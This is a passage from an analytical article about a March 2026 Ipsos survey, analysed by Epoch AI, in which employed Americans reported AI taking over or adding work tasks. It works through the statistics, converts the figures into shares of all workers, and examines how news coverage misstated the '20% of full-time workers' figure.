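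In its press release, Ipsos paraphrases the new tasks as "new responsibilities enabled by AI", which sounds like more than the question asked about. Making a chart for a meeting for the first time is a new task, but few people would call it a new responsibility.

### Why Epoch AI reports 27% and 21%

Epoch AI's higher figures, 27% for replacement and 21% for creation, cover only the 373 work users. They are 51% of employed AI users, and about one in eight of the rest (13%) also reported task replacement. For task creation, the share among the rest is about 9%:

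$$\frac{15 - 0.51 \times 21}{0.49} \approx 9$$

Because of rounding, the true values could be anywhere from 11% to 14% for replacement and from 7% to 10% for creation.

Some people who had used AI mostly for personal purposes also reported that AI had taken over some of their tasks at work. These answers are consistent because the question about work and personal use covered only the past week, while the questions about tasks were about the job in general. For example, a teacher who has AI write quiz questions every term might have used it mostly to ask about holidays in the first week of March.

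106.3 The Fox's *Has AI Started Doing Part of Your Job Yet?*, a radio station's article on the survey, reports that 68% of work users answered no to the question about replacement. That leaves about 5% who weren't sure. By the same subtraction as before, about 80% of the other employed AI users answered no and 7% weren't sure.

Work users were thus about twice as likely as the others to report task replacement. Handing part of a job to AI is itself a way of using AI for work, so people who do this are more likely to be counted as work users, which raises that group's percentage. The difference therefore doesn't show that using AI for work doubles the chance of losing tasks to it.

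### How small or large a "yes" can be

Epoch AI's example of a task taken over by AI is summarising a document. Its example of an added task is a data analysis that would ordinarily have required the worker to know how to code. Both examples are Epoch AI's own, as the survey did not collect detailed examples of tasks. Caroline Falkman Olsson, who helped lead the research, told NBC News that more detailed research would be needed to understand which tasks AI is affecting.

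An office worker who has AI summarise one report a month might save 20 minutes. A translator who used to write every first draft and now only corrects AI drafts has handed over perhaps half the job. Each counts as one yes in the survey. New tasks vary just as much. A worker who can't code might use AI to produce a single chart, or to start making a weekly sales forecast that takes up every Monday.

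People also have to decide how much of a task AI must do before it "does" the task. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a draft email and then rewrites most of it could answer yes, because they no longer start from a blank page, or no, because they still write the email. This problem is probably common, because when Epoch AI went through a list of tasks with workers in July, most described AI as doing only part of a task.

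A task that is new to one worker can be one that a colleague used to do. If the worker who can't code used to send such analyses to a colleague who could, the team does no more analysis than before. The worker would still be right to report a new task, but the colleague might report nothing, having only received fewer requests.

Some new tasks exist only because AI took over old ones. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, point out that a lawyer or an engineer can keep the same job title while moving from producing routine work to evaluating what AI produces. A lawyer who made that move could truthfully answer yes to both questions, even if checking the AI's contracts takes as long as writing them did.

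Other changes may not show up under either question. With AI suggestions, a copywriter might write ten product descriptions a day instead of five. That changes the job considerably, but the copywriter has neither given up a task nor started a new one.

### "Automation" and "augmentation"

Epoch AI calls task replacement "automation", which is close to the usual meaning, but its use of "augmentation" to mean task creation is less usual. Economists often use "augmentation" for help with existing tasks, such as AI suggesting better wording for a report that the worker still writes. The copywriter is a clear case of augmentation in that sense, but not in Epoch AI's.

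The survey therefore does not measure augmentation as many economists would understand it. Augmentation in that broader sense is probably well above 15%, since 59% of AI users had at some time used AI to write or edit text, though not always for work. The AI policy expert Nicolas Miailhe told NBC News that replacement "seems to be outpacing augmentation", but this can only be true of augmentation as Epoch AI defines it. The 20% and 15% are comparable with the shares of automation and augmentation in other research only if the definitions match.

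### Workers who reported both

Epoch AI's report doesn't give the share of work users who answered yes to both questions, but two of its statements put that share between 10.5% and 13.5%. Most of the 27% who reported replacement had not taken on new tasks because of AI, so fewer than half of them, or less than 13.5% of all work users, reported both. Nearly half of the 21% who reported creation had lost no existing tasks to AI, so slightly more than half of them, or more than 10.5% of all work users, reported both. If "nearly half" means at least 40%, the share is at most 12.6%.

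So roughly 11% to 13% of work users reported both kinds of change, and 35% to 37% reported at least one kind (27% plus 21%, minus the overlap). The table shows the breakdown for an overlap of 12%. "No" includes people who weren't sure.

| | Creation: yes | Creation: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement: yes | 12% | 15% | 27% |
| Replacement: no | 9% | 64% | 73% |
| Total | 21% | 79% | 100% |

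If the two kinds of change were unrelated, about 6% of work users (27% of 21%) would have reported both, but about twice that share did. Of the work users who had lost tasks to AI, about 44% had also gained some, compared with about 12% of those who hadn't lost any.

One likely reason is that the people who use AI most have seen the most changes of every kind. Another is that giving up one task leaves time to try something new. Some people may also be more inclined than others to credit AI with a change, and so tend to answer yes to both questions.

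The 15% in the table who lost tasks without gaining any are not necessarily the people with most to fear, because the question about creation covered only tasks that depend on AI. A nurse who has AI draft patient letters and spends the extra time with patients would answer yes to replacement and no to creation, because seeing patients is not a new task. The table therefore can't show how many people had less to do.

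### Was replacement more common than creation?

Of the 719 people in the sample, 20% said AI had taken over some of their tasks at work and 15% said it had added new ones. Because the same people answered both questions, checking whether chance could explain the gap requires a test for paired answers.

People who answered yes to both questions, or to neither, have no effect on the gap, which comes entirely from those who reported only one kind of change. Let *b* be the share who reported only replacement and *c* the share who reported only creation. The gap is *b* − *c*, and its standard error is

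$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b - c)^2}{n}}$$

where *n* is the effective sample size of about 705. Whatever the overlap, *b* − *c* is 5 points. The sum *b* + *c* is 35 points minus twice the overlap, so the standard error is largest if nobody reported both:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.35 - 0.0025}{705}} \approx 0.022$$

The gap of 5 points is 2.25 times this standard error of 2.2 points. A gap must be at least 1.96 times its standard error to be significant at the 95% level, so this one is significant even in the least favourable case, which is no overlap. Any overlap would lower the standard error.

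| Share reporting both | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2 points | 0.6 to 9.4 points |
| 5% | 1.9 points | 1.3 to 8.7 points |
| 11% | 1.3 points | 2.4 to 7.6 points |
| 15% | 0.8 points | 3.4 to 6.6 points |

Probably between 5% and 11% of employed AI users reported both tasks taken over and tasks added. Work users who reported both make up 5% to 6% of all employed AI users. The other employed AI users can add at most about 4 percentage points, because only 9% of them reported new tasks.

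Rounding could weaken the result a little. If the unrounded figures were 19.5% and 15.5%, the gap would be only 4 points, which would fail the test with no overlap but still pass with an overlap of 5%.

Anyone with the individual responses can do the test exactly. Each respondent gets a value *d*, which is 1 for only replacement, −1 for only creation and 0 otherwise. The variance formula that Epoch AI publishes for single percentages then works for the gap as well:

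$$\frac{n}{n-1} \cdot \frac{1}{(\sum w)^2} \cdot \sum \left[ w (d - \bar{d}) \right]^2$$

Here *n* is the actual number of respondents, *w* is each person's weight, and *d̄*, the weighted average of *d*, is the gap. The standard error is the square root of the result.

Among work users the gap is 6 points. With 12% reporting both, its standard error is about 2.5 points and its 95% interval runs from about 1 to 11 points, so the interval also excludes zero, though by a smaller margin.

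The test only rules out chance, and the gap could have other causes. Some of it may come from the wording, since saying that AI does "parts" of a job is a weaker claim than saying that one has started something that would have been impossible or unlikely without it. The 6% who weren't sure could also affect the gap. If everyone unsure about new tasks did have some, and no one unsure about replacement had lost any, more workers would have gained tasks than lost them (21% to 20%). That is very unlikely, but a smaller imbalance of the same kind could easily halve the gap.

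### From people to hours

The percentages are shares of workers and don't measure how many hours the tasks take. AI may therefore have added more work than it removed, even if more workers have lost tasks to AI than have gained tasks because of it.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) provides the standard way to think about tasks taken over and tasks added. Demand for labour falls when machines take over tasks that people used to do (the displacement effect) and rises when new tasks appear in which people have an advantage over machines (the reinstatement effect). They estimated both effects from data on whole industries. They attribute slower employment growth in the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

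Task replacement corresponds only loosely to displacement, and task creation to reinstatement. In Epoch AI's example of task creation, AI supplies the coding skill that a worker lacks for an analysis. The analysis may be new, but if the worker spends only five minutes on it, it adds only five minutes of human work.

Esposito and Zhang propose a measure that would settle the question, which they call the net reinstatement ratio:

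$$\frac{\text{paid hours in additional activities}}{\text{paid hours displaced from existing tasks}}$$

A ratio above 1 means that new activities need more paid hours than automation has removed. If 100 employed AI users answered as the survey's respondents did, 20 would report replacement and 15 would report creation. If each of the 20 lost one hour of work a week and each of the 15 gained two, the group would lose 20 hours and gain 30, a ratio of 1.5, even though fewer people gained tasks than lost them. If the lost tasks took three hours each and the new ones took one, the group would lose 60 hours and gain 15, a ratio of 0.25. The survey's percentages would be the same in both cases. With these percentages, the ratio is exactly 1 when the new tasks take a third longer, on average, than the old ones did.

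Averages of this kind can depend on very few people. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed about 20,000 American workers in the summer of 2026 and found that 33% used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour a week or more. The 9% of workers who reported saving eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved. Respondents came from an online panel and weren't randomly selected, so the exact shares are uncertain. If the hours behind Epoch AI's 20% are similarly distributed, about 40 of the 144 workers would account for more than half of them, and we can't tell from the survey who they are.

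Hours are much harder to measure than yes-or-no answers, because a researcher has to estimate how long people would have spent on a task if AI hadn't taken it over. If AI summarises a report that the employee would never have opened, for example, it displaces no hours. Esposito and Zhang show how much the choice of baseline matters by comparing work in new job titles with employment losses in shrinking occupations, using American data for 1990 to 2018. The ratio of new work to losses is 1.09 if they count an occupation as losing jobs whenever it grew more slowly than total employment, and 2.92 if they count only absolute losses. Neither ratio is an estimate of the effect of AI.

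Official records can supply some of the missing information. Fortune (2025) reported on a study in Denmark that matched workers' survey answers to records of their hours and pay. The study estimated that people who used AI at work saved an average of 3% of their time, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week, and found no mass displacement of workers. Data of this kind can show whether people who say AI has taken over part of their job go on to work fewer hours, but not which tasks changed.

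The new work may also appear elsewhere. *Technology and jobs*, a 2022 systematic review, notes that new technology can raise demand for labour at the companies that supply it, so studies of only some firms or industries can't capture the whole reinstatement effect. The March survey covered the whole country but could still miss such work. An electrician who wires data centres and never uses a chatbot has new work because of AI, but would not have been asked the questions about tasks.

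Timing may also tilt the comparison towards replacement. Esposito and Zhang argue that AI can speed up existing work as soon as a company installs it, while new products and businesses take years to develop. In their simulation of AI spreading over seven years, paid hours dip by about a quarter of a percent and take about seven years to recover. The simulation shows how replacement could be ahead early on even if creation later catches up, but it isn't a forecast.

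### How well people judge what AI does for them

Nobody checked the March answers against what workers produced or how long their work took. This matters if people misjudge their own use of AI, and research suggests that they often get the details wrong.

*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared what people said they used AI for with chat histories they had donated. Only 12 of 52 people correctly named their most frequent type of use. They underestimated how often they asked AI subjective personal questions. After seeing the analysis of their histories, 92% agreed it was accurate, so the mistakes were probably in their first answers. However, the sample was small, and ranking one's uses of AI is harder than saying whether it does part of one's job.

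People also tend to overestimate the time AI saves. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) describes an experiment with simple tasks in which people expected to need about 43 seconds with AI but averaged 86. Their predictions for working alone were close, at 99 seconds against an actual 94. A closely related paper, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), reports results from 1,237 people, who didn't make the same mistake when they imagined getting help from another person. Tasks took about as long with AI as without it, but people said the work felt easier with AI.

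That difference between time and effort could affect answers to the question about replacement. A task that feels easy may seem like something AI "now does for you", even if it takes as long as before. But these were quick tasks in an experiment, where typing a request to an AI can take as long as doing the work. The time saved on a long report could be much greater.

Experienced professionals can also misjudge how AI affects their work. In a 2025 trial, the nonprofit METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for 246 programming tasks. The 16 developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. AI has improved so much since then that the slowdown finding is probably out of date. The developers' misjudgement is more relevant to a survey, because they were judging work they knew well and had just finished.

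The 144 workers could still have been right to answer yes, because the question wasn't about time. A developer in METR's trial could truthfully have said that AI now wrote some of the code, even though the work took longer. Some of Epoch AI's respondents in July reported this combination, with about one in six AI-assisted tasks taking more time than before. It would be a mistake to assume that each yes means time saved, or that an employer no longer needs anyone for the hours saved.

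Workers may also not notice when AI takes over their tasks. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares what European workers and companies reported about AI in 2024. In Slovenia, companies reported about as much use as those in Germany and Austria, but workers reported only about half as much. Some industries showed the same pattern, probably because employees don't see AI that runs in the background. In a few others, workers reported a lot of use and companies only a modest amount, which suggests employees had started using chatbots on their own.

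The March survey was designed to find that second kind of use, and it probably missed much of the first. If a company's accounting software starts sorting invoices with AI, the clerk who used to sort them may not think of it as an "AI service". If the clerk also hadn't used a chatbot that week, Ipsos wouldn't have asked them about tasks AI had taken over. Missing such cases would make the survey underestimate task replacement, while generous answers about small tasks would make it overestimate. There is no good way to tell from the March data which error is larger.

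A more detailed questionnaire would help. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, linked workers' use of AI to detailed lists of occupations and tasks, and found that for most tasks, fewer than half of the workers who do them use AI. With a list like that, researchers can at least tell whether a yes refers to emails or to engineering drawings. Analyses of AI companies' chat records don't rely on workers' memories, but Bick and colleagues found that they tend to put too many chats into general categories common to many occupations. The records also don't usually show whether the user used to do the task without AI.

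## What share of all workers the 20% stands for

Ipsos put the question about task replacement to 719 people, and at least three descriptions of them are in circulation.

| Source | Description of the group | Used AI in the past week? | Working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos' tables | "used AI in BZS1 and employed" | Yes | Any |
| Ipsos' press release | "employed AI users" | Yes | Any |
| NBC News | "full-time workers" | Not mentioned | Full-time only |

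"BZS1" is Ipsos' label for the question about which AI services people had used in the past week. The first version of Ipsos' tables used the same wording, so a later correction didn't cause the mismatch. The press release describes the same group more briefly.

NBC News's subheading describes the 20% as a share of full-time workers, but the 15% for task creation as a share of employees who had used AI in the previous week. Further down, the article describes the 15% as a share of full-time workers too. Ipsos asked the same 719 people both questions, so the condition about using AI applies to both answers.

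### Where "full-time" came from

Neither Epoch AI nor Ipsos published a separate result for full-time workers. Epoch AI's April report refers only to "employed" people, and neither Ipsos' tables nor Epoch AI's page for the March data breaks results down by working hours. The tables don't include a question about employment, so Ipsos probably took employment status from the profiles it keeps of panel members. Epoch AI used those profiles for employment status in October, when "employed" meant working full time or part time.

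NBC News may have had an unpublished breakdown. Its article came out four days before Ipsos' press release and on the same day as Epoch AI's report, which doesn't contain the 20% figure. The article also gives some results to one decimal place, while Ipsos rounds to whole numbers, so the journalists probably had more detailed data. Someone could have calculated the share for full-time workers and got 20% again, which wouldn't be surprising, since about four in five American workers are full-time. Or someone may have written "full-time" when they meant "employed".

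The article's 2.5-point margin of error doesn't settle whether the 20% refers to all 719 employed AI users or only to the full-time workers among them. The margin matches a 90% interval for 20% of all 719. But NBC News gave it for the 15% figure, and at 15% it would match a group of about 560 people, close to the number of full-time workers one would expect among the 719.

So it is unclear where "full-time" came from, although other outlets repeated it, including Futurism (Wilkins). Even if a breakdown by working hours exists, it could cover only those full-time workers who had used AI that week, because Ipsos didn't ask the others.

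### From employed AI users to all workers

Converting the 20% into a share of all workers takes three steps.

1. Employed AI users were 719 of the 2,021 adults in the survey, or 35.6%.
2. A fifth of 35.6% is 7.1%, so about 7% of all adults had a job and reported task replacement.
3. Dividing 7.1% by the share of adults who have a job gives the share of workers.

Ipsos didn't publish the number of employed respondents in March, so the last step needs a figure from elsewhere. For Epoch AI's July survey, Ipsos (2026) screened 1,747 adults from the same panel and found that 1,106 of them, or 63.3%, were employed. The result is about 11%:

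$$\frac{719}{2021} \times 0.20 \div \frac{1106}{1747} \approx 0.112$$

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), the US government's monthly jobs report, gives a slightly lower employment rate: 60.6% in March, or about 161 million of 265.5 million adults. These figures exclude members of the armed forces and people in institutions such as prisons. With this rate, the share is about 12%.

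If Ipsos' panel has too many or too few people with jobs, using the July rate mostly cancels the error, since the same error affects both surveys. The official rate is for the right month and comes from a much larger sample. The table applies both rates to the survey's main results on tasks.

| Result | Share of all adults | Share of workers, July rate | Share of workers, official rate |
|---|---|---|---|
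| Task replacement: 20% of employed AI users | 7.1% | 11.2% | 11.7% |
| Task creation: 15% of employed AI users | 5.3% | 8.4% | 8.8% |
| Task replacement: 27% of work users | 5.0% | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Task creation: 21% of work users | 3.9% | 6.1% | 6.4% |

Epoch AI's 27% of work users is fewer people than Ipsos' 20% of employed AI users, because only about half of employed AI users are work users. Anyone who reads both figures as shares of all workers will get their order wrong as well as their size.

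The July survey offers a rough check on the conversion. The March figures imply that 56% to 59% of workers had used an AI service that week and that about 30% were work users. In July, Epoch AI found that 469 of 1,103 employed adults, or 43%, had used AI at least partly for work in the past week. That group should be larger than the work users but smaller than all AI users, and 43% does fall between the two March estimates. Some habits may have changed in the four months between the surveys.

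### What the conversion assumes

The counts 719, 2,021, 1,106 and 1,747 are unweighted, while the 20% is a weighted percentage. This probably matters little, because weighting lowered AI users' share of respondents only from 51% to 50%. If it reduced the number of employed AI users in the same proportion, the result would fall by about 0.2 points.

The calculation with the July rate also assumes that about the same share of panel members had a job in both months, and that "employed" meant the same thing in both. The definitions may have differed, though. In July, Ipsos asked people directly whether they worked full time or part time, for an organisation or for themselves, and counted anyone who said yes to any of these as employed. If Ipsos used its panel profiles in March, some would have been out of date, such as those of people who had just lost a job. Sampling error could also move the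 11% or 12% by about two points either way.

The most important assumption is that none of the workers who had used no AI service that week would have answered yes. If *r* is the share of them who would have, and 56% of workers had used AI, then

$$\text{share of all workers} = 0.56 \times 20\% + 0.44 \times r$$

The 11% estimate sets *r* at zero. If *r* were 5%, the share of all workers would be about 13%, and if it were 10%, nearly 16%. "One in five workers" would be correct only if *r* were also 20%, but it is hard to believe that people who hadn't used AI that week were just as likely as those who had to say it had taken over part of their job.

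### Why the true share could be higher

But zero is probably too low, because many people use AI at work only now and then. An accountant who has AI draft the notes to the quarterly accounts has handed over part of the job, but would not have been asked about it if the interview came in a week when they hadn't used AI.

Two other surveys suggest how many such people there are. In February 2026, the polling company Gallup asked 23,717 employees how often they used AI in their role (Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* (2026)). Half used it at least a few times a year, but only 28% used it at least a few times a week (The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026)). The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that in March, about three in ten workers had not used AI in the previous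 week, though that appears to be a share of people who use AI in their jobs, not of all workers.

Together, these figures suggest that about 15% of workers (three-tenths of a half) use AI at work but don't use it there in a given week. Among employed AI users who used AI mostly for personal purposes, one in eight reported task replacement. If the 15% would have reported it at the same rate, the estimate would rise by about two points, to 13% or 14%. The increase should be somewhat smaller, since some of the 15% had used a chatbot at home that week and so were asked the question anyway.

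The estimate also leaves out workers who used no AI service that week but had lost a task to their employer's own software, such as a clerk whose accounting program now sorts the invoices. The same is true of non-users who lost work because their colleagues now give it to AI instead, a change that Epoch AI asked about in July. The March data don't show how many workers are in either group.

### Why it could be lower

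Some of the 144 people who answered yes may have overstated how much of the task AI took over. If, for example, a quarter of them still did most of the task themselves and used AI only for a first draft, a stricter question would lower the share of all workers to between 8% and 9%. Careless answers matter less, because even if all 25 respondents who failed Epoch AI's check with an invented service had answered yes, removing them would leave a share between 9% and 10%.

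The panel may be a bigger problem for the 11% or 12% than for the 20%, because the conversion depends on how many workers use AI. If KnowledgePanel has too many people who are comfortable with technology, the converted figure is too high. In the CDC's comparison, two such panels overstated the use of health technology by about a sixth. Correcting an error of that size in the share of workers who use AI would lower the estimate to about 10%.

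These errors partly offset each other, and nobody has measured most of them. A share of all workers anywhere from about 9% to 14% would be unsurprising, but for it to reach 20%, many of the people Ipsos didn't ask would have had to answer yes.

### How many people that is

Multiplying these shares by official employment figures gives numbers of people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts workers aged 16 and over, but the survey covered only adults, so the figure of 161 million workers excludes 1.8 million aged 16 or 17. About 134 million people worked full time.

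| Reading of the 20% | Number of people |
|---|---|
| 20% of employed AI users, as in Ipsos' tables | 18–19 million |
| 20% of full-time workers, as in NBC News | 27 million |
| 20% of all employed adults | 32 million |

NBC News' wording implies 8 or 9 million more people than the survey found. Dropping "full-time" as well, as a reader might when retelling the story, adds another 5 million. The survey's 15% for task creation comes to about 14 million people.

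The wording would still be wrong if task replacement were concentrated among full-time workers. Even if all 18 to 19 million people worked full time, they would make up only about 14% of full-time workers. If they worked part time as often as other American workers do, the share would be 11% or 12%, the same as for all workers. The true share is probably between the two, because office jobs, where AI is easiest to use, are more often full-time than jobs in shops and restaurants.

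In March 2026, one in five employed Americans who had used an AI service in the past week said AI now did parts of their job that they used to do themselves. Those who said so make up roughly 11% or 12% of all workers.

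## How the result was reported and what experts made of it

NBC News published the survey results as an exclusive on April 9, 2026, under a headline about AI replacing work for 20% of full-time employees. Ipsos' press release, which described the group correctly, came out four days later. Most articles that followed still used NBC News' description.

### How the "full-time workers" version spread

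The Hill and the websites of local television stations, including KXAN in Texas, published a report headlined "20 percent say AI has taken over parts of their job". The headline doesn't specify which group the 20% refers to. Futurism, a technology news site, and HRreview, a British publication for human-resources managers, wrote about full-time workers and quoted people who had spoken to NBC News.

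The Ipsos release made little difference to how the result was reported. Allwork.Space's *Half of U.S. Adults Used AI Last Week* (2026), published a day after the release, gives the 20% as a share of "full-time workers" and cites Epoch AI as the source, although the figure isn't in Epoch AI's report. *The Real Impact of AI on Work* (2026), by the economics website Econostrum, followed two days later and described the group the same way. On May 29, twelve weeks after the interviews, McCann (2026) still presented the figure as new in *Study Finds 1 in 5 Workers Say AI Has Replaced Part*.

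Shared mistakes and wording show how some of the articles are related. Wilkins's Futurism article misspells Nicolas Miailhe's first name as "Nichols" and calls the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence the "Global Policy on Artificial Intelligence". *Research finds AI has already automated job tasks* (Reid, 2026) has both mistakes, so its quotation probably came from Futurism. Econostrum repeats NBC News' mistake of reporting that 8% of AI users had used an AI agent in the past week. McCann and HRreview have almost the same sentence about full-time workers for whom AI "had replaced elements of their job".

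So the articles about "full-time workers" don't confirm each other. They probably all go back to NBC News.

Other outlets based their coverage on Epoch AI's report and its figure of 27% for work users. They include the radio station 106.3 The Fox, the Washington, DC newspaper Washington Informer, and the blockchain site CoinGeek. Reid used both figures.

The most extreme wording is in AINewsWire's *Survey Says AI Has Replaced 20% of Full-Time Roles in the US*. AINewsWire is a promotional newswire that offers distribution to more than 5,000 outlets. The second paragraph of this item is about a technology company and gives its stock ticker.

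| Source | Figure | Group | What AI had replaced or taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, press release | 20% | "employed AI users" | "tasks they previously did themselves" |
| NBC News, headline | 20% | "full-time employees" | "work" |
| Wilkins, headline | 20% | "jobs" | "work" |
| Wilkins, text | 20% | "full-time American workers" | "parts of their job" |
| HRreview | 20% | "full-time workers" | "elements of their job" |
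| Allwork.Space | 20% | "full-time workers" | "parts of their job" |
| Econostrum | 20% | "full-time workers" | "their tasks", then "jobs" |
| AINewsWire, headline | 20% | "full-time roles" | The roles themselves |
| AINewsWire, text | 20% | "those employed full-time" | "certain aspects of their work" |
| McCann | 20% | "full-time workers" | "parts of their role" |
| Epoch AI | 27% | "employed AI work users" | "existing tasks" |
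| 106.3 The Fox | 27% | "Americans who use artificial intelligence at work" | "some of their daily tasks" |
| Washington Informer | 27% | "workers who rely on AI for job-related tasks" | "some of their existing duties" |
| CoinGeek | 27% | "those surveyed" | "some of their tasks" |
| Reid | 27% | "workers", then "those who used AI" | "parts of their jobs" |

### From AI users to workers, and from tasks to jobs

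Of the news outlets, the Washington Informer and 106.3 The Fox came closest to naming the group the 27% describes. Neither wording is exact, since someone can use AI for work without relying on it, and the question didn't mention daily tasks. But a reader of either article would know that the figure leaves out people who don't use AI for their jobs.

CoinGeek reported the 27% as a share of "those surveyed", which would be about 546 of the 2,021 respondents. Only about 101 respondents, all of whom used AI at work, gave that answer. Reid's article has three versions: "one in five US workers" in the headline, "27 percent of workers" in the first sentence, and 27% of "those who used AI" further down. Taken literally, "27 percent of workers" would mean about 43 million Americans, but the survey's 27% represents about 13 million.

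Changing only a few words turned a finding about tasks into one about jobs. NBC News wrote in its headline that AI had replaced work for employees. Wilkins' headline has "Work for 20 Percent of Jobs", which counts jobs instead of people but could still mean that only some of the work in those jobs had been replaced. AINewsWire left out "work for" and so reported that AI had replaced the roles themselves.

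The survey can't have found that AI replaced a fifth of full-time jobs, because everyone who answered the question still had a job. A fifth of full-time jobs would be about 27 million, but only roughly 7 million people were out of work for any reason in July, when the official unemployment rate was 4.1%. AINewsWire's text uses the milder phrase "certain aspects of their work", but many people see only the headline. Econostrum also went from tasks to jobs, following a sentence about workers whose tasks AI had replaced with "AI isn't just eliminating jobs".

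HRreview avoided this mistake and explained that AI was changing tasks, not whole roles, but its evidence was weaker than it looked. Both HRreview and McCann wrote that most employees did only one or two tasks with AI on their busiest day. In Ipsos' tables, 62% of all AI users gave that answer. About three in ten AI users had no job, and the question covered personal use as well as work. Allwork.Space correctly reported the result as a share of people who had used AI.

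The wording for new tasks varied too. Ipsos asked about "new tasks at work". Futurism called these "chores", and Reid's article called them "more on-the-job work". Both sound like an extra burden, but Ipsos didn't ask whether anyone was working longer hours. Just over half of the work users with new tasks had also handed some old ones to AI.

None of the articles listed after NBC News' in the table carries a correction about the group. The site that published Reid's article updated it the next day but left all three versions in place. A correction could be very short. On December 1, for example, Epoch AI added a note to the documentation of its October survey explaining that, before delivering the data, Ipsos removes anyone who claims to use the invented AI service. The old text had implied that nobody made the claim. No percentage changed, but readers can now see what the mistake was.

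### Is the labour market already restructuring?

Miailhe gave NBC News the strongest interpretation of the survey. One in five workers reported that AI had taken over some of their tasks, and Miailhe saw this as "labor market restructuring happening in real time". Miailhe also thought governments' time to shape the change was probably running out faster than most of them realised.

The figure in the premise is too high, since only about 11% or 12% of all workers reported task replacement. That is still a lot of people a little over three years after the release of ChatGPT, so the smaller figure doesn't refute the argument. If "restructuring" means that people do different tasks in the same jobs, the survey is reasonable evidence for it. The survey is not evidence of restructuring in the sense of jobs disappearing and workers moving to other occupations, because Ipsos asked about neither.

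The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon did ask about lost jobs, in a survey of 1,250 employed Americans that the polling company YouGov ran in late July and early August. He describes the results in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). About 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, 6% had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9% had received a promotion they believed was related to AI. Dixon, a self-described AI pessimist, was surprised that so few had lost jobs.

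The 3% is only about 38 people, and about as many weren't sure. It could be too low because YouGov asked only people who had a job at the time, which leaves out anyone who had lost a job to AI and was still unemployed. This probably matters less than it seems, because even if a quarter of the country's unemployed people had lost their last job to AI, including them would raise the figure only to about 4%. That would still leave out people who had given up looking for work.

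The 3% figure could also be too high. YouGov's panel consists of volunteers, and false answers can easily inflate a percentage this small. As a share of all employed Americans, 3% would be nearly 5 million people. In the newsletter Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith cites The Economist's count of roughly 200,000 layoffs attributed to AI since mid-2023. Employers don't always say when AI is a reason for layoffs, and workers can't always know why they were laid off, so the true number may well lie between the two. Either way, far fewer people seem to have lost a job to AI than have handed over a task to it.

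Miailhe's other claim, that replacement "seems to be outpacing augmentation", spread almost as widely as the 20%, and HRreview and McCann both repeated the idea. More workers did report task replacement than task creation, and the gap is too large to be chance alone. But "outpacing" is about speed, and Ipsos asked both questions only once, without specifying a period. McCann added that the gap could widen as companies use AI for more important work. That is possible, but a single survey can't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

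Wilkins took the claim further by explaining displacement as less work for humans and augmentation as workers becoming more productive, but the survey measured neither.

Smith cites a US Census Bureau survey of businesses using AI that points the other way. In 10% of them, AI performed a task that an employee used to do, and in 11% it introduced a task that nobody had been doing. In 44%, it supplemented or enhanced an employee's existing work, which is what many economists mean by augmentation. As Smith acknowledges, these are shares of companies, so they don't show how many workers were affected. A manager may also not know that an employee has handed a task to ChatGPT. Still, the results make it hard to argue from the March survey alone that replacement is ahead.

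Miailhe's warning that governments have little time doesn't depend on the 20% figure. Near-daily use of AI among US adults more than doubled between March and August, which is better evidence for it.

### Finer research, and doubts about reliability

Caroline Falkman Olsson of Epoch AI was more cautious. She told NBC News that "we do see augmentation and automation effects" in what people report, but that researchers still had to find out how workplaces and tasks were actually changing. Her comment fits the data best because she claims only that both effects exist and makes clear that the evidence is what workers said. HRreview printed both halves of the comment, but McCann printed only the first, which sounds like a confirmation of the headline when read alone.

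Epoch AI has since done some of this research. Its July survey asked about ten specific tasks. AI had most often taken over data analysis from a coworker or contractor, as reported by 7.1% of respondents. Caroline Falkman Olsson's staff page at Epoch AI also lists a project based on 8.3 million ChatGPT messages from 5,000 people. The most active tenth of users sent 63% of the prompts.

Wilkins doubted the whole story of automation, arguing that AI makes too many mistakes. Wilkins wrote that Amazon's drive to replace workers was slowing productivity, and also cited the payments company Klarna, which tried to do without some of its staff and had to hire people back after 11 months. Wilkins thought the better question was whether AI does tasks as productively as people do.

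It is a good question, but Ipsos asked a different one. A worker who has handed a task to AI would be right to answer yes even if AI does it badly. Klarna also shows that mistakes don't always stop a company from replacing people, at least for a while. If pollsters had interviewed its remaining staff during those 11 months, many might have said that AI had taken over tasks. AI has improved quickly since April, so an argument based on its errors is weaker now than when Wilkins made it.

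Smith has a better reason to doubt that lost tasks mean lost jobs, because it holds even if AI is reliable. Software engineers now write less code, but they spend more time deciding what AI should write, checking that code and fitting it into products. Yet software jobs have grown as a share of total employment. Neither Smith nor Dixon was writing about the March survey, but their evidence bears more directly on jobs than its two questions about tasks.

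### How to report a figure like this one

Most of the mistakes in the coverage would have been easy to avoid.

1. Name the group in the same sentence as the percentage. In Ipsos' tables, it is in brackets before the question. It even fits in a headline, such as "One in five employed AI users say AI does part of their job".
2. Keep "parts of" and "say". Without the first, a task turns into a job, and without the second, a worker's impression turns into a measurement.
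3. Print the question, or link to it. Readers can then see for themselves that one small task is enough for a yes.
4. Give the dates of the interviews, not of the press release. CoinGeek put the survey in early April near the top of its article and in March further down. A reader could easily look up the April wave by mistake.
5. Don't combine percentages of different groups. The 62% who used AI only lightly on their busiest day and the 20% who reported task replacement can't go into one sentence about "employees".
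6. Send experts the question and the group before asking for a comment. An expert who hears only "one in five workers" will comment on one in five workers.
7. Check who was asked before multiplying by the labour force. The 20% applies to the roughly 90 to 95 million employed Americans who had used AI that week, not to all 161 million with a job.

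## What the later Epoch AI surveys asked and found

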